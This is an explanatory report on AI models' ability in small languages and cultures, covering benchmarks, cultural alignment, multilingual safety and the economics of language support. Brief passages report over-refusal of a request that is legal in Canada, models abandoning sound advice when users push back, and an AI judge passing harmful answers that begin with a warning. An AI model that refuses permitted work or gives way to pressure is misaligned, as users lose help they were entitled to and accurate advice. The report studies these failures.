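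Open-weight models perform poorly in many small languages. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), the largest version of Gemma 3 scored 98.6% on a test of basic linguistic ability in the best-resourced languages, but 66.7% in languages with little or no data. Guessing would score 50%. All six model families in the study scored between 60% and 69% in the languages with little or no data, although results varied widely from one language to another. Post-training lowered scores at every resource level, most of all in the languages with the least data. A developer can therefore make a model more helpful to other users while unintentionally making it worse in a small language.

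Commercial models can handle some languages that their makers do not claim to support. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) reports that Balinese is outside GPT-5.4's claimed range of languages, and Akan is outside that of Claude Opus 4.6. Yet GPT-5.4 translated a Balinese sentence about a child's first day at school into English, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same from Akan. Two short sentences are very little evidence, and translating into English is easier than translating from it. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which tested older models, Gemini 2.0 could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic about as well as in English. But across the models tested, translating from English or French into African languages was markedly harder than the other tasks, so a model may understand a speaker but be unable to reply properly.

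Most stateless languages have no test of how well models handle them. *Nsanku* (2026) compares 19 models on translation in 43 of Ghana's more than eighty languages, most of which had no public test before. Its test sentences come from the Bible, probably because few other texts exist in so many of these languages. Developers also train on Bible translations, so a model may do well on these sentences because they were in its training data, and do much worse with a message about a bus or a clinic.

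Markets have done little to improve how well models handle Indigenous languages of the Americas. *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning* (2026) attributes progress in translating them largely to research competitions, whose organisers publish data and tests. *Giving Voice to the Constitution* (2026) shows scores for translating spoken Quechua into Spanish rising over three years of such competitions. Quechua has millions of speakers, so its dependence on researchers is a sign that even a fairly large Indigenous language attracts little commercial interest.

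Many of the entrants start from multilingual models that large companies have released. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) also adapts an existing translation model to the variety of Nawatl used in Santa Ana Tlacotenco, Mexico, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. The project deliberately serves that community's standard instead of a blend of all varieties. A general model learns from whatever Nawatl is on the web, and its makers have little commercial reason to keep the varieties separate.

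The prediction of neglect fits these languages much better than it fits Maltese. But there is little evidence, and most of it comes from open-weight models. The good results for commercial models come mainly from languages used in government, schools and newspapers, and nobody has run anything like the 14 games in Nawatl or Dagbani.

### Speech

For people who seldom write their language, a model is useful only if it can understand speech. Commercial systems lead in speech recognition too, but by less. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026) found that the commercial Scribe v2 got 6.45% of words wrong across the languages of Spain and Portugal. The best open-weight system got 8.12% wrong, but its licence forbids commercial use. The best one whose licence allows commercial use got 16.64% wrong, and several others got more than 48% wrong, largely because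 they did not cover all the languages. A small company building a product on free software therefore starts with about twice the error rate of the free system available to researchers.

African languages fare worse. *PazaBench* (2026) tested speech recognition in 39 of them. Lingala, Luganda and Nyungwe had the lowest character error rates, but even their medians were as high as about a third. Arabic had more than 90% of characters wrong, although it has far more speakers and data than Nyungwe. It did comparatively well when the researchers counted wrong words instead. They attribute the character errors to its script, because developers had trained many of the systems mainly on languages written in Latin letters. These figures combine results from good and bad systems. Omnilingual ASR, a family of models that Meta built to cover very many languages and released for others to use, had the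 lowest errors.

Speech recognition still depends on having enough recordings of a language. *LoASR-Bench* (2026) tested 25 languages and found substantially more errors in those with less than an hour of recordings. Newer models did better than older ones, and further training on the language helped a great deal. Good scores on clean recordings do not always carry over to real conversation. In *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), systems that did well on standard tests struggled with recent YouTube recordings of several people talking. That test counts Japanese and Korean as low-resource, so the trouble with conversation is not limited to small languages.

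In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR)*, Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026) tested a voice application that answers young people's questions about sexual and reproductive health in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe, three languages of Ghana. Of the 50 people who tried it, 92% would recommend it, but only 72% rated the translations good or excellent. The researchers concluded that they were held back by a lack of health recordings and texts that speakers had checked, not by the models or computing power. A better general model would not supply that material by itself.

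## Do models reflect the knowledge and norms of small cultures?

The tests in the previous section mostly measure whether a model can use a language. A model that passes them may still know little about the people who speak that language, or answer their questions according to another culture's norms. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared answers from Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's models with people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. More capable models came closer to people's values in Portuguese, but showed no consistent improvement in some other languages.

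### Text and judgements from elsewhere

A model learns about a community mainly from what people have written, and much of daily life never gets written down. According to *BLEnD* (2024), a test of everyday knowledge, this is why models can give wrong or stereotyped answers about less documented cultures. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) explains that models also tend to handle other languages through a shared internal representation that leans towards English. Models can therefore carry English speakers' assumptions into other languages.

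Companies rarely publish whose judgements they use in post-training, but the open datasets of people's choices between answers are overwhelmingly in English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes one dataset of 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 people. PRISM, the most diverse of the earlier datasets, had 1,500 contributors, but only 1% of its comparisons are in a language other than English.

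Public rankings have the same bias. On the website Arena, visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from an older collection of Arena data and found that 76.3% were in English, the language of about 26% of internet users. Arabic, with about 5% of internet users, appeared once.

When developers translate English examples for post-training, the translations keep the laws, names and institutions of the original. Vij and colleagues, for example, translated a safety prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's work into Cantonese. The Canadian team that checked the translation noted that his copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. A model trained on such an example would learn to refuse a request that is legal in Canada, even if its Cantonese was fluent.

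Translation can also distort test results. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) contains 500 locally relevant questions in each of 31 languages. Replacing them with questions translated from English shifted the best models' scores by more than 20 points in some cases and changed which languages looked difficult.

### Questions a neighbour could answer

Researchers measure cultural alignment by testing models on local facts, comparing their answers to opinion surveys with people's answers, and having members of a group judge the models' responses.

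*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended *BLEnD* to 33 language-region pairs. A typical local question is "What is the most common snack for school children in Australia?" At least five local people answered each question without a search engine or an AI model, and their answers served as the answer key. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, got right.

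| Questions about | Short answer in the local language | Short answer in English | Multiple choice in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 41 | 60 | 91 |
| Basque Country | 46 | 54 | 93 |
| France | 79 | 67 | 97 |

GPT-4.1 answered questions about Ireland better in English than in Irish, but questions about France better in French. The multiple-choice scores are much higher than the short-answer scores because the wrong options come from other countries, and picking the Irish snack from a list of foreign ones is far easier than naming it. The short-answer scores are probably somewhat too low, since a program marks them by matching words and can miss a correct answer when a word takes a different form. When people re-marked one team's Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points, and Irish words also change form a great deal.

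The gap persists in newer models. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) gathered over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, professional and licensing exams. They separated well-documented facts about a place, such as major historical events, from facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and traditional instruments. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged about 84% on the well-documented facts and 69% on the local ones. The same models averaged 77% in the same languages on questions with the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics, so weak language skills cannot explain the whole drop. Gemma 4, the best open-weight model, fell from 80% on the well-documented facts to 57% on the local ones.

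The drop results partly from the definition of a local fact, which covers only facts that English sources seldom record. But much of what members of a small group know about themselves is of this kind. On 13.6% of the questions about particular regions, the models as a whole did no better than guessing in either English or the local language. Among countries with many questions, the share of such questions was highest for Ghana and Nigeria. Both have large populations, so this too reflects what is on the web more than the number of potential customers.

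Models also don't always use their cultural knowledge when they write. In *TALES* (2025), people from across India judged stories that models had written about their cultures and found misrepresented customs and food, even where the models could answer direct questions about the culture.

### Comparing opinions

The World Values Survey asks people how important God is in their lives, on a scale of 1 to 10. Researchers can ask a model the same question and see which country's average is closest to its answer. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used this method with a different values survey to test eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the researchers named no culture, most of the models came closest to the United States.

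This method hardly works for small groups, because national surveys include too few of their members. Britain has roughly 20,000 Quakers, so a survey of 2,000 British adults would on average include fewer than one.

Asking people to judge answers gives more direct evidence. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and, for each one, chose among four answers that expressed different values. To illustrate, the researchers describe a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer expresses hope that the person's faith will bring them strength, while another says that healing takes time.

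People within every country studied differed widely in which answers they preferred, but the 21 models' answers in English were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers. An AI judge classified the models' answers, and it was right 80 to 91% of the time on answers whose values the researchers already knew.

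Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found that raters often cannot choose a traditional answer because no model writes one. When models wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer. Asking for four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%, so the models could evidently write traditional answers but usually did not by default.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset in which 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. It covers the same five countries, the smallest of which is Italy, so it does little directly for Maltese or Druze users.

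### Does it help to ask in the local language?

A question in Greek may bring out facts that a model learned from Greek text, but the model may also understand the question less well. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated these effects using about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked questions about the local culture in both English and the local language, then did the same with questions that had nothing to do with culture. They estimated each model's ability on a scale where the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus the question's difficulty, and calculated:

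knowledge advantage = (local − English, on cultural questions) − (local − English, on other questions)

The second bracket measures how much worse the model is at the language in general. Subtracting it leaves the benefit of asking about a culture in its own language, which was positive in 98% of model-language combinations.

The knowledge advantage was often too small to make up for the weaker language skills. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a cultural question correctly in English, the average language penalty alone would cut that to about 23% in Telugu or Nepali, and the knowledge advantage would bring it back to 43%. For the group with the most data (Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French), the chance would fall to 37% and then rise to 55%. Better general language skills should therefore help a model use the local knowledge it already has. But none of the 13 languages is small,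 and a model has less local knowledge to use in a language with little text.

Romanou and colleagues found that all four current commercial models they tested did better on regional questions in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points, while most open-weight models did better in English. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English, and translation errors could account for some of the commercial models' higher scores in the original language.

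Asking a model about a culture in that culture's language does not help when the model lacks the knowledge. Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, tested models with material from Igbo sources that native speakers had checked. Most models already showed poor cultural knowledge in English. Their knowledge did not get significantly worse in Igbo, but the quality of their language fell. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more cultural knowledge when asked in Igbo.

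### Does it help to describe the user's culture?

Telling a model whose culture to consider usually brings its answers closer to that culture, though not all the way. It did so for seven of the eight models Luther and Brown tested, but the models, including the two made in China, had trouble with Japan and China. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that such prompts reduced the distance from national survey answers by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Chinese. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that some countries remained difficult even after a program searched for the best wording.

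Giving a model facts about a culture can help more than just naming the culture. *ELR-1000* (2025) is a collection of recipes from Indigenous communities in India. Without context, models' translations of the recipes were largely unusable. Gemini, for example, mistranslated star fruit as bamboo shoot. Information about local ingredients and tools improved every model's translations, but human translations were still better. Even with this information, the models tended to replace local details with more familiar Western or global ones.

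### Small groups within large languages

Most of these tests treat a country as a culture, which Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge is narrower than anthropologists' definition. *BLEnD* has separate answers for North and South Korea, and *INCLUDE-2.0* has Spanish questions from 20 countries. But an Indigenous community in Bolivia whose members speak Spanish shares one score with the rest of the country.

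There is more evidence on religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) measured how often models mention religion in answers to everyday ethical questions, giving full marks for any mention of a faith, a practice such as prayer, or a religious leader. According to the summary of its results in *JaleesBench* (2026), 27 models answering 150 questions mentioned religion less than surveyed people expected. They mentioned it more often on abstract questions about existence than on the practical personal problems where people rely on it most. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) covered 14 religious and non-religious groups, including Bahá'ís, Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses, and found that models' advice about joining or leaving a faith depended on the faith.

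The gaps are harder for outsiders to see when Indigenous people mainly speak English. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaiʻi, notes that models mistranslate *moʻolelo*, traditional Hawaiian stories. An auditor who doesn't know the stories may not notice. Finding such errors therefore requires members of the community, some of whom have good reason to hesitate, because companies could use their contributions to train models without giving anything back.

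### How averaging favours the majority

Suppose a user asks, "Our meeting disagrees about selling its building. How should we decide?" Most people would suggest a vote. Quakers traditionally wait until the meeting reaches unity instead of voting. A developer asks 100 raters, two of whom are Quakers, to score two answers from 1 to 10.

| Answer | Score from each of 98 other raters | Score from each of 2 Quakers | Average |
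|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote | 8 | 1 | 7.86 |
| Wait for unity | 4 | 9 | 4.10 |

Training the model towards the answer with the higher average score teaches it to recommend a vote, including to Quakers. Hiring 10,000 raters in the same proportions would not change this. With these scores, the second answer would have the higher average only if Quakers made up more than a third of the raters.

Developers often ask raters which of two answers is better, then train a second model to predict the raters' choices. If that model has no information about who is rating, its best prediction is the answer most raters prefer.

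If the company instead gave each group the answer it prefers, each Quaker would gain eight points, but the average score would rise by only 0.16, to 8.02. A company that watches only its average could easily mistake that increase for random variation.

### Why customisation may be cheap

To serve Quakers better, a company has to add knowledge and norms to its model, but not a language. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much that takes. It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 555 personal dilemmas written for seven religious traditions and one secular philosophical tradition. After the model's first answer, the user argued for a different one. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 to 1 against the tradition's own texts.

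When the models did not know the user's tradition, average scores for the best-served and worst-served traditions were 0.55 points apart, and two traditions averaged below zero. Telling the models in one line that the user was a practising member reduced the gap to 0.31 and raised the score for Sunni Islam by half a point. A one-page guide to the tradition reduced the gap further, to 0.23. With the single line, models usually gave a good first answer but often abandoned it when the user argued. They did this less often with the guide.

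Changing the answer may not always be a failure. GPT-5.6 Terra got the lowest possible score for setting faith aside when a Catholic user asked it to, but many people would want a model to do what they ask. One judge was also among the models tested, and qualified reviewers had checked the dilemmas for only three of the eight traditions. But every version of the test used the same dilemmas, arguments and judges, so the improvement from adding a line or a page is probably real.

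A page of guidance is about 800 tokens. If a company adds it to every message and processing costs $3 per million tokens, it adds about $5 a year to the cost of serving a user who sends 2,000 messages. The main expense is writing the page and getting the group to agree on it, but this costs much less than the roughly $190,000 a year estimated earlier for adding a language to a general model. Users can also describe themselves in a product's settings, and some businesses sell assistants made for one faith, as a later section discusses.

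All of these traditions are well documented, and most have very large followings. A page may help less with the Druze, who keep some of their religious teaching from outsiders and even from many of their own members. It can guide how a model treats a subject, but it can't supply everything missing from the training text.

### Whose version of the group?

A model that matches a group's average answer can misrepresent nearly everyone in the group. If half of a community rates the importance of God at 1 and half at 10, a model that answers 5.5 matches the average but no one's actual view. *Multilingual != Multicultural* therefore compares the whole spread of answers, which avoids this problem but doesn't identify which member of the group is using the model.

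Small religious groups are divided too. To write their Protestant dilemmas, Kadous and colleagues compared the advice that followed from the texts of seven Protestant traditions and found that it agreed on 78% of the questions. They built the test from questions on which the traditions agreed, so it is fair to Protestants in general but leaves out the points on which a small denomination differs from the rest.

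*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that telling a model the user's culture made its answers more accurate than writing in the local language alone, but also more stereotypical. The effect depends on the prompt's wording too. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) concludes that three kinds of prompt are not interchangeable: asking a model to answer for a certain user, to play a member of a group, or to predict what the group thinks.

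These objections are reasons not to let a company guess a person's culture from a name or location. They are weaker against a guide that users choose and can edit. But somebody still has to write the first version, and a community's leaders may describe its norms differently from its younger or less observant members.

### Safety in different languages

A model's norms include what it refuses to help with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a few with plenty of data. In the joint test by government institutes described earlier, safeguards were slightly weaker overall outside English.

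The pattern has exceptions. In the same test, privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in several other languages, and English trailed the best of them by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that were less safe in English than in languages with little data. So a developer can't infer a model's safety in Welsh from the language's size or from results in English.

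Manners and prejudices also differ between places. Vij and colleagues note that French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi speakers tend to find a blunt refusal impolite, so a safe answer in those languages may still be rude. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a Singapore government agency asked more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in models' answers in regional languages. They found over 1,000, and testers from elsewhere would probably have missed some of them.

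Checking a model's safety requires native speakers, as checking its fluency does. In the joint test, an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu answers, often because the judge accepted harmful answers that began with a warning.

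## Why do large AI companies serve small languages, and could they stop?

GPT-5.4 plays dialogue games as well in Maltese as in English, although Maltese speakers could never pay for such a model by themselves. English-speaking customers may be subsidising them, and the company would save money by dropping Maltese only if that is the case.

### When do other customers pay for a language?

In 1975 the economist Gerald Faulhaber devised a test for cross-subsidy in companies that sell several services, and regulators still use it. Other customers subsidise a service only if it earns less than its incremental cost, which is the money the company would save by dropping that service and keeping the rest.

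Of the 400,000 speakers of the language in the earlier example, 20,000 pay for AI, but only 2,000 would stop paying if the company dropped the language. Serving it therefore brings in an extra €48,000 a year. Suppose it shares a model with 99 other languages, and the model costs €100 million a year. The company would spend that €100 million even without this language, so none of it counts as a cost of serving the language. Dividing the €100 million equally would give each language a €1 million share, and revenue from the other 99 would seem to cover nearly all of this one's. The table uses the earlier cost estimates, again treating a dollar as a euro.

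| Support for the language | Extra cost per year | Extra revenue per year | Subsidy from other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the available web text | €35,000 | €48,000 | None |
| The same, plus regular testing | €50,000 | €48,000 | €2,000 |
| Full support, with native-speaker judgements and a specialist | €190,000 | €48,000 | €142,000 |

Basic ability in the language needs no subsidy, even if revenue is only €35,000 and the language contributes nothing to the shared model. The subsidy begins when the company pays people to check and improve the model's answers. The costs are rough, and the table ignores some extra customers that better support would attract. But a rough estimate of the right cost is more useful than a precise figure for the wrong one, as Berg and Weisman argue in a study of telephone pricing.

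Faulhaber (2005), in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, complained that people often misapplied the test. One mistake is to check services one at a time. Suppose two related languages each need €90,000 a year for computing, judgements and tests, share a specialist who costs €100,000, and each bring in €120,000. Dropping either one would save €90,000 and lose €120,000, so each passes the test on its own. Dropping both would save €280,000 and lose €240,000, so the pair receives a subsidy of €40,000. A manager who reviewed the languages separately would keep both, but reviewing them together would give the manager a reason to close the whole programme.

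A second test is whether any customers pay more than it would cost to serve them alone. If the company in this example breaks even, its remaining customers must pay exactly €40,000 more than that cost, so the two tests give the same result. *Maximizing US Postal Service Profits from Competitive Products* points out that this is less simple when a company does not break even. The large AI developers have been losing money, so investors, rather than other customers, may be paying part of any subsidy.

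### Ability that comes with the rest of the model

Companies get much of a model's ability in small languages as a by-product of improving it overall. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes how Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, trained GPT-3 further on 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the model still could not produce correct Icelandic. GPT-4 was already much better at Icelandic before Miðeind worked on it, though it made grammatical errors and got cultural facts wrong. OpenAI adds that training on human feedback then had an effect with just 100 examples. The page is promotional and gives no scores, but it fits the earlier finding that most leading chatbots can converse in Catalan without listing it as supported.

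Software companies also noticed, decades ago, that adding languages gets easier after the first few. In *Need software in, say, Icelandic?*, a 2001 Christian Science Monitor article on software translation, the industry researcher Rose Lockwood estimated that nine languages were enough to reach 95% of people online, and added that "once you are in nine languages it is much easier to be in 30". The other 21 would bring in little money but cost less to add than the first nine.

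In June 2024 Google announced its largest expansion of Google Translate, adding 110 languages with the help of its PaLM 2 language model. They included Breton, Faroese, Northern Sámi and Manx, and Google added Inuktut, an Inuit language of Canada, later that year. Manx has a few thousand speakers at most, and nearly all of them know English, so sales cannot explain why Google included it. The low cost of adding one more language makes such a decision possible, but the company still needs a reason to make it.

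Dent and colleagues explain why companies often don't serve small languages. Existing tools work well enough for the languages that make money, and better recognition of rare languages brings no clear revenue. It also adds the moderation and support costs described earlier, and coordinating the teams responsible can take more effort than the technical work.

### What Iceland offered Microsoft

Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, has been trying to persuade technology companies to support its language since the 1990s. Microsoft at first refused to translate Windows into Icelandic. According to Martin Vermeer's summary on Linux Today of a June 1998 Seattle Times report, the company considered the market too small and assumed that Icelanders knew English anyway. It also refused to let Icelanders do the translation themselves. In terms of the break-even formula, N was small and bilingualism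 reduced the share of additional customers.

Microsoft reversed its decision in January 1999. Menntamálaráðuneytið's *Tungutækni* (1999), an Icelandic education ministry report on language technology, explains that the government promised a campaign against software theft in return. Copying was common in Iceland, which reduced the market and weakened the country's negotiating position. The report also recommended warning producers that they would lose some or all of the Icelandic market if they did not adapt their products.

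Licences may have given Microsoft an economic reason to agree to the translation, which The Christian Science Monitor overlooked when it wrote that the company had given in to pressure without any economic justification. The state audited the software its agencies used and reminded their managers of their legal duties, and about 95% of Icelandic schools signed licensing agreements with Microsoft. If Microsoft gained some of those paid licences only because it agreed to the translation, they count as revenue from Icelandic under Faulhaber's test. The government had no figures for its agencies' spending on licences, so it is unclear whether the translation paid for itself.

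Translators finished the Icelandic Windows 98 in April 2000, but sales to the public were negligible, and schools hardly used it either. Althingi's *Svar menntamálaráðherra við fyrirspurn Jóhanns Ársælssonar um íslenskan hugbúnað*, the education minister's written answer to parliament, reports that retailers blamed this mainly on timing, because Microsoft released a new version of Windows soon afterwards and did not translate it. The state had spent only 1.1 million krónur, roughly $15,000 at the time, on negotiating the deal and checking the translation, but the deal secured Icelandic for only one version.

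Bilingualism was still an obstacle a few years later. The Los Angeles Times' *Iceland Has a Word for It* reported that Icelanders had taught their children English so well that Microsoft saw no need to translate Windows. By 2018, Microsoft had added Icelandic to its translation service, alongside more than 60 other languages (Microsoft, 2018).

*Tungutækni* proposed that the state spend 225 to 250 million krónur a year on language technology, in the hope that the work would support itself within five to ten years. Iceland was still paying for it twenty-five years later. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *The Icelandic Approach* (2024) states that the local markets for many small languages cannot support the development of language technology, so the money has to come from elsewhere.

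### What Iceland offered OpenAI

Iceland had much more to offer by the time it approached OpenAI. From 2019 to 2023 the government paid the full cost of core projects, including text collections, recordings and spelling checkers, and reimbursed companies for half of what they spent on suitable products. It released the results under licences that allow anyone to use them commercially, and the public donated thousands of hours of speech. The writers' union agreed that authors could contribute book manuscripts if the programme cut them into fragments of about 500 words, shuffled the fragments and left out the authors' names. A model could then learn from the prose without being able to reproduce a whole book.

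In May 2022, Iceland's president and culture minister took a delegation to the United States to show technology companies how easily they could add Icelandic. The most successful meeting led to a collaboration between Miðeind and OpenAI. For the first round, Miðeind recruited 40 volunteers, who chose the best of four GPT-4 answers and edited it into an ideal one. According to the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic*, Icelandic was the first language other than English to be included in GPT-4's development phase.

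By September 2024 OpenAI had received more than 4 billion words of Icelandic, almost eight times the amount of Welsh in Penedo and colleagues' web collection. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs says OpenAI used the text for GPT-4 Turbo and every later model up to that date, and that Miðeind's tests confirmed that the models improved gradually with each update. The experiments also exposed problems with rare letters and with how the models split Icelandic into tokens. OpenAI used this feedback to improve support for several languages, especially in GPT-4o, which had a larger and more multilingual vocabulary.

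So Iceland paid for much of the work that makes a small language expensive to support, and OpenAI learned how to improve its models in other languages too. OpenAI's incremental cost, which is the cost that matters in Faulhaber's test, was probably low enough that very little Icelandic revenue would cover it. Other communities will find it harder to offer the same research benefit, since a company learns less from its fiftieth small language than from its first, but Wales reached a similar agreement. Maginative's *Welsh Government Partners with OpenAI to improve Welsh language ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI was also working on Hausa and Yoruba, which each have tens of millions of speakers.

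Anthropic's work in Iceland is closer to an ordinary sale. In November 2025 the company and Iceland's education ministry announced a pilot that would give hundreds of teachers access to Claude. If the pilot led to a contract for 5,000 teachers at €100 each per year, the company would earn €500,000 a year, more than ten times the €48,000 from individual subscribers in the example. Unlike a single subscriber, a ministry can also make good Icelandic a condition of the contract.

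Iceland's government has not concluded that the companies will now take care of Icelandic on their own. All Things Nordic's *Iceland's AI Plan Puts Language and Public Services at the Centre* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an expert group the government appointed presented 69 proposals on AI, including some on Icelandic language technology.

### Future customers, reputation and the threat of rules

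Companies also add languages because they expect the market to grow. *Breaking down language barriers*, a 2004 news story, reports that Microsoft chose new languages by looking at computer sales, growth rates and market potential. The company planned versions in nine Indian languages, including Telugu. Irish and Welsh were on its list because users or governments had suggested them. Expected growth is a good reason to invest early in Telugu or Hausa, but not in Maltese.

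Serving a small language can help a company's reputation more than its sales. At a US Senate hearing on AI regulation in May 2023, Senator Alex Padilla asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about language inclusivity. Altman gave the company's work with Iceland as an example, according to Fox News' *Language and cultural inclusivity for chatbots 'very important' to OpenAI's mission* (2023). A good example to give legislators may well be worth more to the company than several thousand subscriptions, though Altman's answer doesn't prove that OpenAI did the work for its reputation. This motive favours languages with a president or minister who can announce the partnership, and a company gets most of the publicity on the day of the announcement.

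Regulation was mostly only a possibility in these cases. Iceland and Wales both relied on agreements, and Altman was speaking to people who might write the rules. A company that wants to avoid legal duties has some reason to show that they are unnecessary, but that reason disappears if legislators lose interest.

Research can be a company's main reason for serving small languages, especially when it gives its work away. In 2025, Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages. Most of these languages have too few customers to justify a product, but a system that can learn a new language from little data is also useful to Meta in large languages. Meta let others download the system. It can stop improving the system but can't take back copies people already have, so communities are more secure than they would be relying on a service Meta runs.

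### A coalition without binding duties

Many of these companies have joined the Gates Foundation's coalition on language data, launched in September 2026. Its roughly 60 partners include Anthropic, Google, the OpenAI Foundation, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Meta. In their joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the partners aim for an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years.

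In the first year, they plan to speed up work on shared open data, tests of progress, working tools, and safeguards for privacy and consent. Some partners will collect data, while others will pay for it, build it into models or make applications. If the plan works, it will lower the added cost of each language for every company at once, much as Iceland's programme did for Icelandic. The open data would also remain available if a company left.

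But the statement sets no governing body, budget or minimum contribution for each partner. In it, the partners promise to report on their progress but do not say who will decide whether AI works well enough in a language for that language to count. Pollard reports that the foundation had announced $1 billion for AI the week before, but that money also has to cover health, education and farming. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, says it would want to build the language data even if AI development stopped today. The foundation may therefore continue the work if companies lose interest.

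Most of the coalition's regional partners are in Africa or South Asia, which is another reason to expect it to do little for Europe's small languages.

### How companies stop

Companies can withdraw from a language by leaving it out of future updates. Microsoft released Windows 98 in Icelandic but left Icelandic out of the next version. In October 2023 the language-learning company Duolingo paused its Welsh course. Learners kept the existing lessons, but the company stopped updating them so that it could concentrate on languages in greater demand. The course was popular for a language with fewer than a million speakers, but it competed for staff time with courses in Spanish and English.

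An AI model can get worse in a language with even less warning. Some chatbots handle Catalan without listing it as a supported language, so their makers have no promise to withdraw if a new version writes it badly. Post-training can also make a model worse in a small language, as it did in the open-weight models described earlier, and a team that doesn't test the model in that language would not notice.

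Moving users to a cheaper model can have the same effect, since Anthropic's older models differed far more in their performance in Yoruba than in Korean. If a company cut costs by moving all its free users from its best model to its weakest, Yoruba speakers could lose a usable product even though the company had made no decision about Yoruba.

### What competition does to a subsidy

Competition makes it harder for a company to overcharge some customers to serve others at a loss. Telephone companies once used profits from long-distance calls to keep local service cheap. New rivals offered only long-distance calls, charged less for them and took the customers who had been paying for the subsidy. Switzerland avoids this problem in broadcasting by funding its smaller languages through a compulsory fee, but AI companies have no such protection.

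The subsidy is much smaller in AI, though. If a company fully supported 100 languages like the one in the first table, the subsidy would be €14.2 million a year, or 28 cents for each of 50 million paying customers. A rival that served only the large languages could charge 28 cents a year less, but hardly anyone would switch for that.

Rivals are a greater threat when they sell a cheaper model for everyone. A bank with mostly English-speaking customers might replace GPT-5.4 in its chatbot with an open-weight model at a fraction of the price. The open-weight models in the 14-game test did much worse in Irish than in English, so the bank's Irish-speaking customers would get worse service because the bank chose a model based on its English. To keep the bank's business, the company that sells GPT-5.4 is likely to cut its prices, and then it has to find savings.

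A model's basic ability in a small language would probably survive those savings, because in the example, leaving Welsh web text out of a large training run would save about €35,000 and lose more than that in revenue. Testing, native-speaker judgements and cultural guidance are more vulnerable. They need staff and budgets that a manager can cut at once, while the damage appears gradually and mostly in languages the manager cannot read. Cutting the tests also removes the main way to detect that damage.

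The developers' finances in late 2026 suggest that they can afford this work but have reasons to look for cuts. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI in the same quarter. Full support for 100 small languages would cost about $19 million a year, or 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at that rate, so cutting it would barely reduce either company's losses. But companies sometimes cut small programmes anyway, particularly when no large customer would complain.

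### Would falling costs make withdrawal pointless?

There is a good argument that none of this will matter for long. Each generation of models has needed less special work to handle a small language, as Miðeind found when it moved from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Translators had to rewrite every Windows menu and message by hand for each version, whereas a new AI model learns Icelandic from text its developer already has. If AI also takes over most of the testing, a company will save almost nothing by neglecting a language and may lose a few customers.

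This is convincing for basic ability, but the cost of people would have to fall a long way before full support paid for itself. In the example, the total cost would have to drop by about three quarters, from €190,000 to the €48,000 the language brings in. If one specialist looked after ten languages instead of one, that cost would fall from €100,000 to €10,000 per language. If AI also halved the cost of judgements and testing, to about €26,000, the total including €35,000 for computing would be about €71,000, which is still €23,000 too much.

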